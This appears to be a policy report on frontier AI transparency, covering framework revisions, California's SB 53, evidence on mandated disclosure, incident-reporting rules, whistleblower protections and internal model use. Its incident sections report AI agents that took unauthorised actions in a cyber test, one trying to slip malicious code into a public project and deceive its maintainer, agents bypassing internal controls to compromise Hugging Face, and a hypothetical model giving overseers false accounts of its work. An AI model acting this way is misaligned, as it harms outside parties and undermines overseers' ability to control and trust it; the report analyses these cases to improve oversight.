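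Developers have varied in how openly they report changes to their frameworks. Meta openly stated in its change log that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft lengthened the interval between reviews of its framework from six months to twelve and described this as "adjusting the update cadence". OpenAI dropped a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access", leaving only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its change log. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework without changing the version number, and the new text no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable ones available.

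Companies' identification of material changes shows no visible improvement since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. They left 60% of material changes unidentified in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it, though this is too few revisions to attribute the increase to the law. The statute requires a justification, but a company can explain its reasons at length without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

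A redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, would do most of this automatically. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not for the largest, in February 2026, when its announcement did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes. xAI published no account of its June 2026 revision, in which Zhu counted 44 material changes. One of them removed a requirement that a model be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The limit was lax, but outsiders could have checked it. The missing account raises the question of whether xAI complied with SB 53, although Zhu does not allege a breach and the statute does not define a material modification.

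These percentages are less reliable than they appear. Zhu designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases alone. The reliability checks used Claude models, whose developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies studied. The models often disagreed with Zhu's final codes about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. When Zhu counted by document section instead of by individual commitment, the share of unidentified changes fell from 64% to 49%. The finding that most changes loosen commitments is more reliable, because it held when the coder changed. It also fits the Future of Life Institute's conclusion that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

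### One risk in two companies' documents

Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and a careful reader can learn a lot by comparing their documents.

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | Version 3.0 of its framework: a model "has been used" to make AI progress accelerate substantially "from historical rates" | A tier called "Automated R&D" in its compliance framework |
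| What changed | The previous version gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example, and also covered models that could be used this way | Revised in June and July 2026, after a general revision of the risk tiers in March |
| The company's explanation | It had "sharpened" its definitions | In June, to "better reflect the underlying threat model"; in July, to match its Responsible Scaling Policy |
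| Access to the old wording | Public | Anthropic withdrew the three earlier versions |
| The panel's view of its testing | Slightly less detail in its model cards than the other leaders | One reviewer praised its tests of autonomous research |
| Independent audit | None | None |

The rows on wording come from Zhu and the last two from the Future of Life Institute. A reader can conclude that both companies watch for this danger and that Google DeepMind loosened its definition in version 3.0. A new model that could double the pace of AI research, but had not yet been used to do so, would have met the old definition. Under the new one, the company could say the threshold was still some way off, and even after the speed-up happened, it could argue about what counts as substantial.

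Anthropic's change log shows that the threshold moved and roughly why, but not whether it became stricter. The redlines for the Responsible Scaling Policy help a little, since Anthropic aligned the two documents. This material doesn't show which company would act first if both had the same model, because neither gives a number that can be compared with the other's test results.

### An alleged breach, and compliance without information

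In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. That demand is fair when the unclear rule is in a company's own framework, because the company can rewrite it. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law.

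A company can also comply while revealing very little. AB 2013, a separate California law, requires developers to publish information about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documents, but that these vary in detail and are sometimes vague. Google's brief statement covers all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube to Gemini. Anyone checking whether these companies had published something would mark all three as compliant, but would learn little about the data used to train any particular model.

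### Why companies stay silent

Companies mostly say they withhold information to protect it from competitors. Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 questions in the transparency index. Google argued more specifically that details of its training data could help attackers corrupt that data, and that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could let rivals or criminals reconstruct its methods. Among the companies that refused to take part, one told Wan and colleagues that its staff were too busy, and another said that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses.

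The last excuse is easy to reject, because the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Their customers may ask for disclosure, since a company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of its risks. Lack of time is also a weak excuse for the largest developers, since start-ups such as Writer and AI21 Labs managed to answer.

Security is a good reason to withhold details but a poor one to avoid a whole subject. Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason to withhold information elsewhere, yet both are among the eight companies that describe how they protect their model weights from theft. Wan and colleagues think disclosure at this level poses little or no security risk.

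Competition is harder to dismiss as a reason for withholding information. IBM answered all 34 questions about what went into its model, and Writer published its training costs, but neither was trying to build the most capable system, so their figures were worth less to rivals. DeepSeek is a better test because its R1 model competed with the leading American ones. The company still disclosed details of its final training run and how it divided computing power among its teams, though not the total computing power it used. However, it had already released the model's weights publicly, so it had less left to protect than Google does.

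*The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency*, an older comparison by Americans for Responsible Innovation, scored Meta's Llama 3.2 far above six closed models and suggested that a company with other sources of revenue could better afford to be open. But Meta's score in the transparency index halved between 2024 and 2025, though it still had that other revenue. Business models can therefore explain only part of the difference between companies.

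The risk of being sued gives companies another reason to withhold information, though they seldom mention it. Describing training data could expose them to copyright claims, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. Published evidence of a model's risks could likewise help people who claim that it harmed them. The example of more open companies is weaker evidence against this reason for secrecy than against the others. IBM gains customers by naming its sources, and its advertising contrasts its models with others "trained on pirated data", but a developer that expects to lose in court has good reason to say nothing until a law requires it to.

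## When disclosure changes what companies do

A disclosure law improves safety only if the companies it covers change their behavior. Bommasani and colleagues expect greater transparency to advance accountability, competition and public trust, and to help consumers and policymakers make better-informed decisions. Governments have required disclosure from restaurants, hospitals, banks and chemical plants, with very uneven results.

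### From publication to response

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) treats disclosure as a form of regulation. A government can tell a factory how much it may emit, or how much tax it will pay on its emissions. Under a disclosure law, the company publishes facts, and its managers have to work out from other people's reactions whether to change anything.

They call this four-step process an action cycle. The company publishes information it would otherwise have kept private. Someone with power over the company, such as a customer or a regulator, understands it. That person acts differently, and the company notices and changes its practices. People use the information only if it matters to their goals, reaches them when they are deciding, and makes sense to them. Managers are just as selective about what they notice. If sales of a sugary cereal fall because shoppers are reading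 the label, the manufacturer may wrongly blame a rival's advertising.

Behaviour can also change without any benefit. Shoppers who respond to a label by switching to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat don't lower their risk of heart disease. But companies sometimes improve before anyone reacts, because they expect bad publicity.

The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex got partway through this cycle. The Midas Project spotted what it considered a violation, but it had no power over OpenAI and needed the attorney general to act.

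### The case that disclosure usually fails

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) reviewed research on loans, medical consent, contracts and other fields, and concluded that failure is inherent in mandated disclosure. Much of its evidence is that people don't read what is disclosed. One company hid an offer of $1,000 in a software licence, and nobody claimed it until four months and 3,000 downloads later. In a study of online contracts, about one person in 1,000 scrolled through the terms, and the median reader spent 29 seconds on a page, although the pages averaged over 2,000 words. Even motivated readers struggle. In a large study, breast-cancer patients considered survival rates important, but fewer than half understood them.

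They argue more generally that disclosure works only if legislators, companies and readers all do a long series of difficult things correctly. If each of the four steps in the action cycle succeeded 70% of the time, independently, the whole cycle would succeed about 24% of the time. They also think disclosure displaces better regulation. In a post about *More Than You Wanted to Know*, his later book with Schneider, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "cannot be fixed".

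The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that the two scholars overreach and ignore many cases where disclosure seems to work. That seems right, at least for AI. Most of the scholars' evidence concerns ordinary people facing an unfamiliar decision, whereas the main readers of a frontier developer's risk report are regulators, researchers, journalists and competitors, who read such documents for a living. The scholars' worry that disclosure displaces better regulation is more relevant. California's legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53 largely because of industry opposition, but the disclosure rules may have made the audits easier to give up.

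### The record in other industries

*Full Disclosure* rates eight American policies, using the published evaluations of each.

| What companies or hospitals disclose | Who can use it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Financial results | Investors and their advisers | Highly effective |
| Restaurant hygiene grades, Los Angeles | Diners | Highly effective |
| Mortgages by race, sex, income and area | Community groups, bank regulators | Highly effective |
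| Nutrients in packaged food | Shoppers | Moderately effective |
| Toxic releases from each factory | Regulators, environmental groups | Moderately effective |
| Hazardous chemicals at work | Workers, employers | Moderately effective |
| Death rates after heart surgery, New York and Pennsylvania | Patients, doctors, insurers | Ineffective |
| Plant closures and mass layoffs | Workers, local communities | Ineffective |

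Restaurant hygiene grades are the best-known success of disclosure, but part of the evidence for them has not held up. In December 1997, a month after a television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County ordered restaurants to display a grade in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspection scores, tax records and hospital admissions before and after the change. Scores rose by about 5%. Hygiene had previously made no difference to a restaurant's revenue, but now an A brought in 5% more than a B on average. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. This was the most important result, because the scores might have risen only because inspectors had started grading more generously.

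Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that admissions were already falling when grading began, because a huge salmonella outbreak in Southern California was fading. When they applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell relative to the rest of California, but accept that the fall is not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California, which is the fairer comparison. By then nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide had adopted restaurant grading, and people had cited the 20% figure in 61% of the adoption debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

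Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that diners respond to grades, but it is less clear that kitchens became cleaner. The Transparency Policy Project, which the *Full Disclosure* team runs, acknowledges some evidence that inspectors became more lenient. The presentation of the information also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A warning message on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second warning.

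The Toxics Release Inventory, created by a 1986 law, is a closer parallel to AI because the data are technical and few members of the public look at them. Factories report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release every year. Environmental groups used the figures to choose campaigns, and regulators used them to choose enforcement targets. Some chief executives, who had to sign the reports, said this made them focus on their total pollution for the first time. Manufacturers did reduce their releases, but some of the reported reductions came only from changes in how companies estimated them. Fung, Weil and colleagues point out in *The Political Economy of Transparency* (2004) that some manufacturers may also have switched to unlisted and perhaps more toxic chemicals. Journalists named the "worst" polluters by weight, although a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than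 a pound of another. Fung, Graham and colleagues note in *Transparency Policies* (2007) that nobody systematically audited the figures, so nobody knew how accurate they were.

Publishing surgical death rates distorted behaviour more seriously. A hospital can improve its figures by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients. Ho and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Dranove and others, which concluded that report cards on heart surgery reduced social welfare because of this kind of selection. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe similar findings that hospitals became reluctant to treat severely ill patients, costs rose and outcomes worsened, especially for the sickest. Other studies found that care improved, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better surgery and how much from healthier patients.

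Since 1988, large American employers have had to give 60 days' warning of a plant closure or mass layoff, but this requirement had almost no effect. The notice is simple and highly relevant to workers, but it arrives long after managers have made the decision. A company can also avoid giving notice by spreading layoffs out in groups of fewer than 50.

Social media companies began publishing transparency reports voluntarily, starting with Google in 2010. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, found that each company chose what to measure and how, which made the reports hard to compare and let companies report mainly what suited them. New voluntary reporting also declined steeply after 2021. The EU's Digital Services Act then made reports compulsory and specified much of their content. In the first round, which covered 19 platforms, X disclosed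 that it had at most two content moderators with Dutch as their main language and at most two with Polish, compared with more than 2,000 with English. A Dutch official could use the Dutch figure in a complaint. The disclosure is evidence that a mandate can expose a problem, but it does not show that X fixed the problem.

### Measures, timing and who bears the harm

In *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, the last chapter of their book, Fung, Graham and Weil list six features of problems that suit disclosure. Two of them are that people agree on how to measure the problem and that readers are willing and able to act. The plant closures suggest that the information must also arrive while the company can still change course.

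Frontier AI companies set their own thresholds and choose their own tests, so readers can't rank them by danger as diners rank restaurants. The chapter criticises American reports on drinking water for a similar lack of comparable measures. A standard set of tests would help, but the hospitals' experience suggests that developers might try to avoid publishing alarming results. The easiest way to do that is to leave a test out of their framework and never run it.

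Some harms become visible sooner than others. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, customers complain within weeks and the developer can retrain it. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the first unmistakable evidence might be an attack. Readers therefore have to act on test results and forecasts, which a company can dispute more easily than harm that has already happened. The public also gets the transparency report on the day of release, when the decision is already final, whereas factory workers get 60 days' notice of a plant closing. The main hope is that developers will fix some problems before release because they know critics will read their results.

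Catastrophic risk also fails another of the chapter's six tests, that uneven results must be acceptable. Disclosure lets some people protect themselves while others carry on as before. The chapter's counterexample is leaded petrol. Congress could have required labels and let drivers choose. It banned leaded petrol instead, because lead can damage children's brains and legislators thought it unacceptable to leave some communities more exposed than others. A pandemic started with an AI model's help would mostly kill people who had never used the model or read its system card. By the chapter's reasoning, this kind of danger needs binding standards, with disclosure as a supplement.

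### Who could put pressure on a developer

Business customers have influence because many can switch models fairly easily. They can use system cards and descriptions of security practices, and can demand more information in their contracts. But they mostly care about reliability, data leaks and copyright, so a bank, for example, has little commercial reason to reject a cheaper model because it slightly raises the risk of a pandemic.

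Pressure from investors is also limited. Disclosure of company accounts works well because executives' pay often depends on the share price, and managers at Google and Meta watch their share prices as closely as anyone. Shareholders can use risk reports to estimate the cost of future lawsuits or regulation. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so even a perfectly informed market would underprice a disaster whose damage far exceeded the company's value.

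Insurers could in principle do better, because they can demand unpublished evidence before they agree to cover a developer and charge more if its safeguards are weak. But they normally set prices from past claims, and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. An insurer that can't price a risk may simply exclude it from the policy, which puts no pressure on the developer to reduce it.

Rivals understand the documents better than almost anyone. They can copy a good safeguard or publicise a competitor's weak one, and a company that already meets a high standard may want the law to impose it on everyone else. But rivals can also copy weaknesses. Some companies' pledges to pause now depend on what competitors do, so when one developer publicly weakens its commitments, that can free the others to do the same.

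Courts can act on a company's disclosures without waiting for markets to react. California's attorney general can enforce the promises in a published framework, and a company's public statements can serve as evidence in other cases. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

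Whatever the court decides, the case is likely to make executives and their lawyers more careful about what they say. American doctors raised a similar concern when they opposed public reporting of medical errors, warning that physicians might hide mistakes to avoid liability. The risk is real, but it is a better reason to require disclosure than to forgo it, because executives can stop giving candid interviews while a large developer in California must keep publishing its risk summaries.

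Regulators have the best combination of expertise and power, and mortgage lending is the most useful precedent for them. Few borrowers looked at the lending data, and banks paid little attention to it day to day. But community groups used it to document racial discrimination, and a second law, the Community Reinvestment Act, required banks to meet community lending obligations when they wanted to merge. Executives then became very sensitive to the figures, because critics could use them to challenge a merger. Critics have no similar opportunity in California, where a frontier developer can release a model without anyone's approval. New York's ownership statement comes closest, but it is unrelated to model safety.

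## Reports of incidents and reports by employees

Frameworks and transparency reports describe what a developer expects to happen. When something goes wrong, a regulator can learn about it from the company's incident report or from an employee who reports the company.

### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. In California's statute, as AGORA reproduces it, the term covers four kinds of event:

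- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without authorisation, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

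Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. If foreign spies copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, its developer would not have to report the theft under these laws until it led to an injury.

The EU's AI Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to notify the AI Office and national authorities of serious incidents, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the Code of Practice counts an incident as serious if it involves a death, grave physical or psychological harm, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a major cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights. The threshold of one death is far below the state laws' threshold for a catastrophic risk.

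| | Usual deadline | Urgent cases | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovering the incident | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, the police or another suitable authority |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours after the company determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | As in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services; urgent cases as in California |
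| Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe it | As in California | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general; urgent cases as in California |
| EU Code | Up to 15 days, depending on severity | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office and national authorities |

BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the two European deadlines for urgent cases. The starting point matters as well as the number of days. A Californian company that spent a month investigating odd behaviour could argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only at the end. That would be harder to argue in New York, because the 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

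### What the reports contain and who reads them

A report to an American state can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. California and New York also ask on their forms whether the incident involved internal use. A company may amend its report if it later learns more, but doesn't have to. Reports under the EU Code must contain much more. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it and the root cause. They must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

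The Code also requires companies to look for incidents by following media reports, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users a clear way to report problems. The state laws require developers only to describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents, so a company that searches less will find and report fewer of them.

Ziosi and colleagues argue that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and they note that the state still has to decide how to sort incoming reports. New York can more easily address reports that contain too little information, because under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the new office may consider requiring further information after an incident.

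The public learns little from this reporting. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Officials in each state must instead produce an annual report of anonymised and aggregated information, starting on 1 January 2027 in California, on 1 January 2028 in New York and by 1 January 2029 in Illinois. The annual reports must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Because the laws cover so few companies, officials will find it hard to describe an incident in useful detail without revealing which company was involved.

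Officials may pass individual reports to other parts of government. None of the three statutes provides for warning other developers, although similar models may have the same flaw. Members of the public can also report incidents, but officials are only required to review reports from developers.

### Testing the definitions on a real case

In late July 2026 AISI, the British institute, was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts at one challenge by seven models, with open internet access and the developers' filters against misuse switched off. In ten attempts, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to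 deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute told GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted others affected. It then published an account. Dunton (2026) covered the incident on 6 August in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. On 23 October, AISI published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

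California's law was the only one of the three state laws in force in July, and it almost certainly did not require Anthropic to report the incident. The law covers incidents "pertaining to" a developer's models, so Anthropic could have had a duty to report even though somebody else ran the test. But nobody was hurt and nobody stole any weights, so only the deception clause could have applied. The clause's exception for tests designed to elicit deception probably wouldn't have applied, since AISI was measuring hacking ability and had not told the agent to deceive anyone. However, the clause covers only deception against the developer, and the model deceived a stranger.

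If the clause had covered deception of anyone, and Anthropic had learned of the events on 28 July, California's deadline for reporting them would have been 12 August, after the press had covered the story. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been 31 July.

The European rules probably didn't apply either, because a failed attack is hard to call a breach. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the developer might well have had five days to tell the AI Office, assuming the model was on the European market. California would still have required nothing unless the damage reached catastrophic scale. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A reporting duty that applies only when nobody stops the attack will miss many of the warnings regulators most need.

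No general federal law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found that a company may have no clear obligation to disclose alarming model behaviour in tests unless it involves a data breach, harms consumers, affects investors or falls under an industry-specific rule. Public companies, for instance, must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. A bill in Congress would require developers to report dangerous model behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight.

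In July, OpenAI disclosed a case that comes closer to California's definition. Its agents bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The controls were OpenAI's own, but the agents may have bypassed them without deceiving anyone. Whether the event was reportable depends on details that OpenAI knows best.

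### A near miss and a discovery in training

Suppose an engineer testing an unreleased model sees that it has found a gap in the network restrictions and is about to connect to an outside server. She stops it. The model has deceived nobody and done no damage, so no law requires a report. The company may mention the episode in its next confidential summary on internal use if it judges the episode relevant.

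Staff at another company, who weren't testing for deception, discover during training that a model has been giving its overseers false accounts of its work. The states wrote the fourth clause for this situation, but the company must still decide whether the behaviour demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". It could reasonably say no if the model was hiding shortcuts in routine programming tasks, but should say yes if the model was concealing how much it knew about pathogens. A lawyer might also argue that a half-trained model isn't yet a "frontier model", because the definition refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations.

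| | California | New York and Illinois, from 2027 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test in July 2026 | Almost certainly not reportable | Same definition, not yet in force | Probably not, because the attack failed |
| Near miss in an internal test | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Deception found in training, no harm | Within 15 days, if the company judges the increase in risk material | Within 72 hours, on the same condition | Not reportable as an incident |
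| Theft of weights, nobody hurt | Not reportable | Not reportable | Within 5 days |

Europe hears about stolen weights and the states hear about deceptive models. A legislature could sensibly require both.

The exception for tests designed to elicit deception has a good purpose, because without it the companies that test most thoroughly would have the most to report. But developers look for deception mainly in such tests, so much of what they find will be exempt from reporting, however worrying it is.

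### How aviation collects near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The United States responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected more than two million reports since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew describe mistakes and close calls in confidence. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, pays for the system, but NASA runs it because pilots didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes the names, puts the reports in a public database and sends alerts about urgent hazards.

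People who report also get some protection. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty, though it can still record the violation. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. Pilots also have a personal motive to report, since unsafe flights endanger them too.

A reporting system for AI would have to differ in several ways, starting with anonymity. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so removing a company's name from a report wouldn't hide its identity for long. A rule about how officials may use reports would be more reliable. The regulator could promise not to fine a company for a near miss that it reported promptly and hadn't caused deliberately, and could fine it heavily for concealing one. The European Commission's *Safety & Security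 Chapter* takes a small step in this direction by having signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

In Illinois, companies must send their incident reports to the attorney general, the only official who can sue them for a penalty, so their lawyers will read every sentence first. A technical body with no power to punish, such as AISI or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would probably receive franker reports. It would also be better placed to tell other developers what to check.

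Voluntary reporting alone is unlikely to be enough, because a developer that describes a near miss may reveal its methods and damage its reputation, while others get most of the benefit. A workable reporting duty might cover any case in which a model acts against a real outside system without authorisation or gets past a control meant to contain it. AISI's case and the engineer's would both qualify. Companies would also need to keep good records before an incident happens. According to the European chapter, information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time anyone learns of the incident.

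### Whom an employee may tell

A company can decide that an event isn't reportable, and regulators would normally never know. An employee who disagrees can tell them.

California's law protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for disclosing a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and it may not use a contract to prevent such disclosures. Employees are protected even if they are mistaken, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe what they disclosed.

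Employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The list omits journalists, outside researchers and California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the company's own incident reports. Illinois's list includes its equivalent agency.

An engineer who maintains the computing cluster and finds something alarming may not be a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a violation of the law, but many dangers don't break any law. For example, a company can legally release a risky model if its framework allows it.

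Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and must share reports with its directors and officers every quarter, except with any director or officer accused in the report. This could help when middle managers are suppressing bad news, but it is less useful when the directors already know.

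California law gives a covered employee a strong position in court if her company fires her after she makes a disclosure. She has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask the court for an early order to stop the retaliation, and the company may have to pay her legal fees if she wins.

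The Illinois General Assembly copied the prohibitions but not these remedies, and its act creates no private right to sue. A fired employee there would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. New York's law has no whistleblower section, as CSIS points out, so employees there depend on general labour law. An EU directive protects whistleblowers, but the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter thought existing protection too limited. They asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel, which it did in November 2025.

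### How contracts have kept staff quiet

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and those who signed couldn't mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, refused to sign, although the equity made up most of his family's wealth. After the story came out, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released former employees from the terms.

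Agreements like these work even if the company never sues. Employees of a private company often hold much of their wealth in shares that they can sell only when the company allows it, so they have reason to stay on good terms with it for years after leaving. Outsiders can't tell whether a former employee's silence means approval.

California and Illinois now forbid contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures. A company can still ask them not to speak to the press or to researchers outside government. California's definition of a covered employee doesn't mention former employees, although people often speak up only after leaving.

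### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. His office wrote in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage people from warning the federal government. The bill would protect current and former employees. According to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), they could report a security flaw or safety failure to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss. If the company retaliated, they could win back their job and twice their lost pay.

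The bill has support from both parties. MeriTalk, which covers technology in government, named three Democratic and two other Republican senators as co-sponsors, along with a Republican and a Democrat who planned to lead a companion bill in the House. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a later release from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, mentions a letter of support from 22 groups. But in June 2026 the bill was still with the Senate committee that received it the day it was introduced. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

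### What employees know and what stops them

A published risk report gives a company's conclusion. An employee may be able to reveal that the team asked for three more weeks of testing and got four days, that managers moved a threshold after seeing that the next model would cross it, or that nobody ran a test at all. Auditors may find some of this in internal records, but people seldom write down the most embarrassing reasons for a decision.

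Employees who report concerns are often wrong or only partly right. Large developers divide the work among many teams, so someone who sees a frightening test result may never see the safeguard another team built in response. An official who receives a report needs the expertise to judge it and a way to obtain the rest of the evidence. Without routine inspections, a vague but accurate warning could easily lead to no action.

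Trade-secret law is another obstacle. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. That helps an employee who believes her company has broken its own framework, since breaking it is illegal in California. The law offers much less protection to someone who wants to report a danger that breaks no law, and none to someone who shows the evidence to a journalist.

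The law can do little about employees' fear of reporting. Only a few companies do this work, their staff know one another, and an employer may avoid hiring a known whistleblower without giving a reason. If only five people have seen a document, a tip about it offers little anonymity. Money doesn't make up for the risk either. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. If California did the same, a tip that led to its maximum fine for one violation would earn at most $300,000, which may be far less than the employee's shares are worth.

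From 1 January 2027 California's attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymised information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. A low number of reports could mean that companies are behaving well or that their staff are afraid to speak. The number will be easier to interpret if the attorney general also says how many of the reports led to an investigation.

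## Models used only inside the company

Much of what the public knows about the most powerful AI models comes from employees who talk to journalists, and California's protections for AI whistleblowers don't cover talking to journalists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources described unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

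An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic may slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI's answer doesn't help with a model that is never released. Anthropic's addresses the problem directly, but outsiders can't check how responsibly a company behaves in private.

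Alarmed employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the sources may not be typical. But some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mills also attributes the hack of Hugging Face to unreleased models.

### Why the risk starts before release

Suppose a company finishes a model in March and releases it in September. For those six months, the company uses agents built on the model to write training code, run experiments and produce data for the next model, with access to systems that no customer could reach. If the model makes a subtle error in that code, or sabotages it, the damage could carry over into the next model before any outsider has tested the first. A system card published in September would come after six months of internal use.

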